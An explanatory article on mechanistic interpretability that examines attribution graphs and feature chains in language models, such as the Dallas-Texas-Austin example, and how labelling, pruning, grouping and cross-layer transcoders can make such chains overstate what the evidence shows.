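# Post-hoc narratives in interpretability: feature chains and how to test causal claims about them

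## Feature chains and the claims they make

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining the computation inside it. Explanations of language models often take the form of a feature chain, a sequence of internal signals in successive layers. Each signal has a human-readable label and supposedly causes the next, and the last supposedly causes the output. For example, a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the chain runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". This chain is as easy to follow as a line of argument, but it calls for care because it would be just as easy to follow if the model had reached "Austin" some other way.

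### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. That score is the token's logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. In between, the model holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and revises it layer by layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions:

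- vector after attention = vector before + outputs of the attention heads
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions, so information from "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using a collection of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a nonlinear function and adds a contribution back to the vector. Attention heads and MLPs only add to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream, so at any depth it can be split into the contributions of everything that came earlier. The method below depends on this split.

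An explanation needs units smaller than "the MLP in layer 12", and the obvious candidate is the single neuron. Early work on neurons ran into trouble because many respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

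If that is right, the unit to study is a direction in the network's internal space, which may involve thousands of neurons. Researchers find such directions by training a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions of which only a few are active on any one token. Each direction is a feature, which a researcher labels by reading the texts on which it is most active and listing the tokens whose logits it raises.

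Sparse autoencoders, the first popular dictionaries, learn to reconstruct a model's internal vectors. They describe the model's states well enough, but they are awkward for tracing the steps between them. To find how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, one still has to work through all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues developed the transcoder to avoid this.

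The case against neurons has weakened a good deal during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons can be described concisely and that it is possible to predict when they fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

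Neurons are part of the original model, so using them avoids the worry that a trained substitute computes differently. But a chain of labelled neurons implies the same causal claims as a chain of transcoder features, and those claims need the same evidence.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) introduced the version behind most published feature chains, extending the method of Dunefsky and colleagues.

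The work begins with training a transcoder, a wide and sparse substitute that takes in what an MLP takes in and predicts what the MLP puts out. Each of its features has two vectors. The encoder vector decides how active the feature is: its dot product with the residual stream gives a number, the pre-activation, which becomes the feature's activation if it clears a threshold and otherwise becomes zero. The decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature adds to the predicted output. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, training minimises

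‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where the first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises heavy use of features. The constant λ sets the trade between them.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, 235 features are active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error is about 22%.

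Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which on its own only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were all prompts that the original completed correctly but without high confidence.

A rough copy isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the next step corrects it for the specific prompt. The researchers measure the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position, then add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed into later features but have no inputs or label.

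They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, using the values from the original model's run. With those fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. As a result, the graph shows what attention carried from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

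The corrected and frozen version, called the local replacement model, exactly matches the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. This match is guaranteed because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute their outputs through the same steps.

Now the edges can be worked out. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*,

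A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source, and the weight w(s→t) measures how strongly the target's encoder picks up what the source's decoder writes, summed over every linear route between them. When two features sit at the same position and no attention head intervenes, the weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this factor stays the same on every prompt, while the activation varies. The formula has travelled well: *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same product for a model that takes in images as well as text.

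Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for splitting up the pre-activation instead of the activation. The pre-activation is exactly additive, and it stays informative when the feature is inactive and its activation is zero.

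A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has five incoming edges.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "country names" | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| error node | – | – | 0.3 |
| **Pre-activation** | | | **3.5** |

The "Texas" feature receives 5.0 × 0.7 = 3.5 from "Dallas" and 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 from a "state" feature, for a total of 4.0. "Dallas" therefore affects "say Austin" both directly and through "Texas". If "Dallas" is set to zero, its direct edge of 0.5 disappears. "Texas" also drops from 4.0 to 0.5, so its edge to "say Austin" shrinks from 2.0 to 0.25. The pre-activation of "say Austin" falls by 2.25, from 3.5 to 1.25, with 1.75 of the drop coming through "Texas" and 0.5 from the direct edge. These sums are exact inside the local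 replacement model as long as no other feature switches on or off, but they are predictions for the original model.

The last step is to trace back from the output. The algorithm starts at the logits of the most likely next tokens and computes all the edges coming into them. It then does the same for the most influential sources of those edges, and repeats this until it reaches the tokens of the prompt. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph and group similar features into supernodes, each of which they label and treat as one step.

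### The Dallas graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, by finding the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out which it does.

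In the graph, features for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a "say Austin" group. An edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through the "Texas" group.

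Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning. People tend to leave out the shortcut when they retell the example as Dallas, Texas, Austin. The omission matters because the graph gives the relative size of the two routes only for the replacement model. It does not show whether Claude would still say "Austin" if the Texas route were blocked.

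Lindsey and colleagues also say that they chose their published cases, including this one, from the prompts where their graphs gave them satisfying insight, which were about a quarter of those they tried. They say the diagrams simplify even these cases, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses about Claude.

### Five claims in one picture

A diagram with arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "say Austin" can be read as at least five different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

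| Claim | In the Dallas case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Claude's internal state contains the information "Texas" | The feature is active on text about Texas and quiet elsewhere, or a simple classifier can read "Texas" off the state |
| Edge | The graph has a positive edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" | The edge calculation |
| Effect | Changing the Texas features changes Claude's answer | An intervention in Claude itself, alongside comparable changes to unrelated features |
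| Mediation | "Dallas" influences the answer by way of Texas | A change to the input's effect while the Texas features stay fixed, to see how much of the influence survives |
| Procedure | Claude finds capitals this way for other cities and other wordings | Mediation tests on many prompts that played no part in finding the chain |

The claim that a feature is present is the easiest to establish and proves the least. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier trained on the model's internal state could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task doesn't require planning ahead. Information can also be in the residual stream without any later component using it. So a feature that reliably activates for Texas shows that the model represents Texas, but not that the output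 "Austin" depends on that feature.

The edge claim differs because it concerns the replacement model, where it holds by calculation. Hanna and Ameisen call the edges exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Extending the claim to Claude requires a further premise, that Claude and the replacement model respond alike to the same change.

An intervention in the original model gives evidence that the intervention has an effect, but it does not establish how the model normally produces its output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher changes some internal values and the model starts to refuse, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not support calling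 those values *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might do the same job, and a change that is enough to shift an output need not involve anything the output normally depends on. Similarly, a model that usually recalled "Austin" directly from "Dallas" could still have Texas features strong enough to change its answer when a researcher intervenes on them.

Mediation concerns the route by which one feature affects another, and the measured effect depends on which features the experimenter holds fixed. In the invented example, removing "Dallas" lowers "say Austin" by 2.25 if "Texas" is free to respond, but by only 0.5 if "Texas" is held at its original value. Both figures are correct, and the difference of 1.75 is the part of the effect that passes through "Texas".

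Hanna and Ameisen ran a test of this sort on Qwen-3, a family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant". The "accountant" features might raise the logit of "an" directly, or they might work through separate "say a/an" features. Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct route open. Switching the features off did less damage than it did without the freezing, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of their influence must therefore pass through other features. This result covers only the part of the chain from the planned word to the output. If a chain begins at a word in the prompt, the part from that word to the planned word needs the same test.

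The claim about procedure goes furthest beyond what a single graph shows. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" in a joint review by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They write that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Similarly, a graph for Dallas doesn't directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general. Finding that out takes many related prompts, which researchers have begun to assemble. *ADAG* (2026), for example, uses a set of questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. With such a set, researchers can count the cities for which the state features mediate the city's effect on the answer, and those for which the model uses the shortcut from city to capital.

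A post-hoc narrative is an account that someone builds after seeing the features and the output, and that claims more than its evidence supports. For instance, it might infer that the model uses a feature because the feature is present, or infer mediation from an edge. The account may be true, but it hasn't been put to a test it could have failed.

It is easy to make a causal claim without meaning to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an AI judge that screens graphs and scores them from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. Its instructions reserve high scores for graphs with a hidden concept "clearly doing real work" or a chain in which every hop is necessary, and they cite Dallas and Austin as the model case. This is a reasonable way to pick out graphs worth a closer look. But calling a step "necessary" is a claim about what would happen if it were missing, and the judge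 supports its scores by citing supernodes.

Two surveys suggest that published papers often have the same kind of gap. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, since a verb like "encodes" sounds causal to some readers but not others.

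Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked instead for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result rules out every mechanism but one. For the Dallas chain, one such assumption would be that the direct route does not take over when an experimenter disturbs the Texas feature. None of the ten papers they read had a section stating its assumptions, and eight wholly or partly used a validation score in place of them. The ten papers were hand-picked, and only one coder assessed them. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to contain them.

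By this standard, the Dallas graph on its own supports the claim that Texas features feed "say Austin" features in the replacement model. The claim "Claude works out the state and then recalls its capital" would be a post-hoc narrative if it rested only on the graph. But Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

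## How labelling, pruning and grouping turn a graph into a story

Before researchers can suppress "the Texas features", they have to decide which features those are. The raw graph has thousands of numbered nodes, while the published diagram has a handful of labelled boxes. To produce the diagram, an analyst chooses a prompt, labels features, prunes the graph, groups the remaining nodes and picks a path to describe. Each choice discards information, and the analyst usually makes it already knowing that the model answered "Austin".

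### Which prompt to show

Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases existence proofs. One well-tested case can show that a mechanism operates somewhere, but not how common it is. In one case, Claude ends a couplet with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" are active before the second line begins, which suggests that Claude plans the rhyme. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, which a reader couldn't learn from the "rabbit" diagram alone. Either Claude doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words it plans.

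Automation lets researchers select a few graphs from many more candidates. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a search that started with 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. The researchers used ratings from the AI judge described earlier to narrow the graphs to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the open model Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers had the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning, which may be right, but they reached this reading after seeing the continuation. "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so river features could be active even if the model was not planning to name a particular river. Among 1,000 graphs, a few would also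 probably look like planning by chance.

### Labels and the examples behind them

Ameisen and colleagues label features mostly by hand. Features near the input or output are fairly easy to label, since they respond to a particular word or promote one. Features in the middle layers are harder, so the researchers may look beyond the example texts and promoted tokens to the other features that each one connects to in the graph. This is sensible, but it makes the argument partly circular. If they label a feature "Texas" because it sits between "Dallas" and "say Austin", the fact that the chain makes sense is no longer independent evidence for the label.

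Addition is one of the few areas where researchers can check labels exactly. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They found they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling the same features from ordinary text. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because the number that followed in the example texts ended in 5. A feature with that meaning would also be active for 7 + 8.

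When Claude computes 36 + 59, the "6 + 9" feature comes first and feeds a separate "sum ends in 5" feature. The wrong label would have changed the story by making the last digit of the answer seem to arrive a step early and leaving out the step that works it out. The mistake came from looking at what followed, and an analyst who already knows the model's answer is tempted to use the same information.

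A label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. The label "say 'during'" would therefore fairly describe what such a feature does on one prompt, but it suggests a general-purpose part that the transcoder doesn't contain. The same could be true of "say Austin", and a single graph isn't enough to tell.

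### The same neuron on different datasets

The classic warning about labels comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of the language model Google released in 2018. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear label for the neuron, but no two of these labels agreed.

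To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were top sentences and which were drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

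Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The result for random directions is more worrying, because nobody had reason to think BERT used those directions.

This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each dataset occupies its own region of that space. Within one dataset, the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic. In another dataset, the farthest sentences lie somewhere else. The top examples for a direction might therefore resemble each other even if the model made no use of that direction.

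Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a label on several datasets. Practice has since improved. Ameisen and colleagues draw their examples from four public collections and show texts that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, but this still wasn't enough to catch the "6 + 9" error.

Another gap is what *ADAG* calls locality bias. Analysts usually look at the words around the point where a feature is active and at the tokens it promotes there. This works if the cause is nearby and the effect is immediate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In deeper layers, a short excerpt could easily leave out the text that activated the neuron.

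### How far to trust automatic labels

No one can read examples for 30 million features, so language models now write many of the labels. One model reads texts that activate the feature and proposes a description. Another tests the description, for example by using it to guess which new texts will activate the feature. Machine labels often score as well as human ones on this kind of test. For the groups in the Dallas example, *ADAG* reports how well a model could predict from the label alone which input tokens drive each group. The average correlation was 0.78 for human labels and 0.77 for machine labels. The machine labels did better at predicting a group's effect on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. The machine labels had an advantage because the method generates several candidates and keeps the one that scores best.

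The last link of the chain has a much looser label than the middle one, which the averages don't show. Labels for the middle group, "Texas", scored at least 0.87 on every comparison, but those for the last group, "say Austin", scored between 0.44 and 0.67.

A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers each judge the machine-written labels of about 100 features by hand, then used a classifier to extend the verdicts to the rest of 16,384 autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. By this rough method, 45–51% of the features had good explanations, and most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern to explain. When they sorted features by score thresholds instead, they classed 58% of the patternless features as well explained. They measured this against reference labels that one author settled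 with an AI model's help, not against known truth.

The experts were open to suggestion too. One of them read the machine's summary of a feature, "missing", before looking at the texts. The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. On a closer look, the expert found the pattern in phrases such as "citation omitted". This expert reversed two other verdicts in the same way. The two experts who looked at the texts first did not have this problem. An analyst who expects to find "Texas" could just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept a label on too little evidence.

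Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are repeatable. They rescored features from two models after changing the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label or the label's wording. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When only the random draw changed, that share was at most 0.35 across four scoring methods, and about zero for two of them. For three of the methods, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

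The wording of the labels stayed similar while their scores moved, so this finding is more about the scores than the labels. Still, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder get noticeably higher scores than features which don't. So the scores can reveal a difference between two large sets of features, but a single high score is a poor reason to trust the label on one box in a diagram.

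### What pruning removes

Software prunes the graph before the analyst reads most of it. The method of Ameisen and colleagues starts by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. A node's influence is then the combined strength of all its paths to the output, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths and so on, which gives

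B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and B contains the total influence of every node on every other. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that carry 98% of what remains.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, and costs about 20% in completeness. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that are still in the graph, as opposed to error nodes or pruned ones. The exact trade depends on where the analyst sets the first threshold. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, the figures are:

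| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand to keep the graph readable without losing important paths. A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to tell as a story than one of 236, but it leaves out much more of what contributed to the answer. The omitted contributions are mainly small, but together they can be large.

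Pruning also makes the graph look more focused on one theme. The ranking starts from the model's most likely output tokens, so whatever survives has some bearing on them. A pruned graph for "Austin" will be full of features about Texas and capitals even if most of the active features concerned something else. Pruning is meant to do this, but it means that a coherent theme in the graph is weak evidence of anything.

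### Which features count as one step

Even the default graph in this example has 55 nodes, so the analyst groups them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand. They may group features because they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, and they say the choice depends on which facet matters "for the claim we are making about the mechanism". In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different ways, but the model needs only the initial D for its acronym, so they group all three into one supernode.

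That simplification is harmless, but others require more trust from the reader. To explain how the model knows that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the analysts grouped into one supernode a feature for "Michael", one for the full name, some for other celebrities, and some that also respond to unrelated things. One of these is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible, because it may well play the same role as the others on this prompt. But a reader who sees the box "Michael Jordan" can't tell that this feature is in it, and the analysts probably wouldn't have included it without knowing what the prompt was about.

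Ameisen and colleagues didn't score the coherence of their groups, leaving readers to judge whether they are sensible. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* has since partly tested this kind of grouping, using 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, a model had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups, 22% for random groups and 81% for groups made by an automatic method that considered the 50 most influential features. The human and automatic groups are therefore far from arbitrary. But the test measures similarity of description, and features with similar descriptions can have opposite effects on the output. When *ADAG* applied a standard clustering method to neurons from the capitals task, 14% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on every output token considered.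 Its own method, which takes these effects into account, cut this to 0.1%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also automates grouping, using features' responses to related prompts.

Automatic grouping is useful partly because someone must write the rules down. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the model that forms the groups is given the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. Its instructions are to drop any group with "no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning chain or predicted output", discard groups about grammar, and put features for irrelevant senses of a word into a separate group. Another rule is meant to limit the resulting bias by requiring group names to come from the features' descriptions and not from the prompt. A person grouping features by hand probably follows similar rules without stating them. These rules make the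 graph readable, but they also guarantee that whatever remains will look like reasoning towards the answer.

### Which path to tell

The last choice is which boxes and arrows to show. In the invented example from the previous section, the five edges into "say Austin" add up to 4.5, ignoring signs. An analyst who draws only the two strongest, from "Texas" and "say a capital", shows 3.2 of that, or 71%. This leaves a clean path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A reader would expect removing "Dallas" to lower "say Austin" by 1.75, the amount that passes through "Texas", but the actual drop is 2.25.

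We usually don't know how much a real diagram leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem. This is reasonable for a figure meant to highlight one mechanism, but the completeness scores in the table above apply to the pruned graph, not to the simplified diagram that people mostly remember.

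### Why a longer chain is more convincing

A chain with more steps contains more claims, so it has more ways to be wrong, but people tend to find a more detailed story more believable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their most famous example was Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

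Another of their experiments is closer to feature chains. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year, and another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates. Adding the invasion made the scenario less probable, but easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the break. Similarly, adding a "Texas" step to an account of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" makes the account easier to believe but less probable.

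The arithmetic is simple. A chain of three features has three labels and two arrows. Suppose each of the five is 90% likely to be right, and that they are right or wrong independently. The chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. One more step adds a label and an arrow, and brings it down to 48%. To be 90% sure of the original chain, an analyst would need to be about 98% sure of each part.

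The assumption of independence is probably false. The whole chain is right more often than independence implies if errors cluster, as when a single misunderstanding of the prompt spoils several labels, and less often if errors never coincide. With each part at 90%, the true figure could lie anywhere from 50% to 90%. The 90% is itself only an illustration, and would be high for automatic labels that nobody had checked.

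Detail can also make an explanation seem better than it is. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) compared two ways of describing the same six attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Explanations written by a language model scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for fill-in-the-blank templates. The scoring rewarded details such as exact percentages and the names of everyone in the prompt. Yet removing the six heads reduced GPT-2 Small's preference for the right answer by only 22% on average. This was a small student project, but it shows how an explanation can score higher without accounting for any more of the model's behaviour.

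### The case for imperfect labels

Ameisen and colleagues reply that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. A hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong, and a 59% chance of being right would be excellent for a first guess. A slightly wrong label also may not matter much. If a box called "Texas" also contains a feature for the American South, suppressing the whole box could still show whether the answer depends on features of that kind.

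*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* provides the best support, testing an automatic method on 100 two-step questions about capitals. Half had a US state as the middle step and half had a country. The method used labels based on only five example texts per feature, but still produced a group for the correct middle step in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activity raised it, so the labels had led to features that affect the answer.

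However, the researchers knew which middle step to look for, and a model shown "Dallas" and "Austin" can supply "Texas" from general knowledge. All but one of the 100 graphs contained features for the middle step, so the experiment barely tests how often the method would report a step that isn't there. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier work found.

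To guard against fitting the story to the evidence, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. They could not then change a label to match a surprising result, although they already knew the model's answer when they chose the labels.

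## How the replacement model can drop, merge or invent steps

Even if every label and group in the Dallas diagram were right, the diagram would still describe the replacement model, and Claude might reach "Austin" by other steps. Two procedures can agree on every answer and still work differently. For example, one sorting program swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another sorts each half of the list and then merges them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about transcoders. Researchers who judge a substitute by whether its outputs match the original's will miss any difference that doesn't affect the outputs.

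A transcoder has to match more than the final answer, because training compares its predictions with the output of every MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this limits how far the transcoder's computation can diverge from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that held the same items in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this constraint because its features can write to later layers. Its prediction for layer 12 may be correct even if no feature in layer 12 was active.

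### A network with two steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) show the problem in a network small enough to check completely. They set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and a XOR b is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Its neurons apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

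The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. So e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are the same, and g + h works the same way for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

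| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, giving it up to 32 features per layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features worked as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the right values for both layers. The other four activated on inputs where one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

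A graph of this CLT would have arrows directly from the inputs to i, and none from e, f, g or h. Intervening on e shows that this is wrong. In the first row of the table, e and g are both 1. If an experimenter sets e to zero between the layers, the real network computes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but the CLT graph implies that i stays at 1, because nothing in it connects e to i. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs could not have revealed this error, because the CLT is correct on all 16.

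Lange and colleagues also trained a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer. This transcoder recovered both steps. Its second-layer features took their input from e, f, g and h and were active only when the expression was true.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

The cause lies in how training charges for features. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the sparsity penalty for one feature is

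λ × tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, and λ and c are constants. W is one long vector, made by joining the feature's decoder vectors for every layer it writes to. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line at first, then levels off at 1.

Joining the vectors makes the penalty smaller for one feature that writes to many layers than for separate features that each write to one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers has a joined vector of length √N, because lengths combine as the square root of the sum of squares. One feature that writes to nine layers is therefore penalized about as much as three features that write to one layer each, and the levelling-off of tanh lowers its relative penalty further. Some CLTs have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, so writing to extra layers isn't penalized at all.

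Sparse training doesn't necessarily favor the real steps, even though a lookup table usually needs far more entries than a stepwise calculation. The penalty applies only to active features, so a huge table adds little to it if each input uses only a few entries. Some first-layer features also have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output, and having them write more adds little to the penalty. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model may have too many possible inputs for lookup tables to work, which would force a CLT to learn more of the intermediate steps.

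Their preferred fix is to apply a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, so that the total penalty for N layers is N instead of √N. They hadn't tested it when they published. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 replied to their online write-up that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of skipping in language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the true steps in advance, so the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small under otherwise matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every depth. They then traced several dozen prompts through Gemma 2 2B using existing transcoders of both kinds. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of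 the features' direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

Step-skipping would produce both patterns, but they could also arise without it. A model may compute something early and then repeat it in later layers, and a CLT is designed to represent this repetition as a single early feature. The Gemma transcoders also came from different teams, so other differences in training could account for part of the gap.

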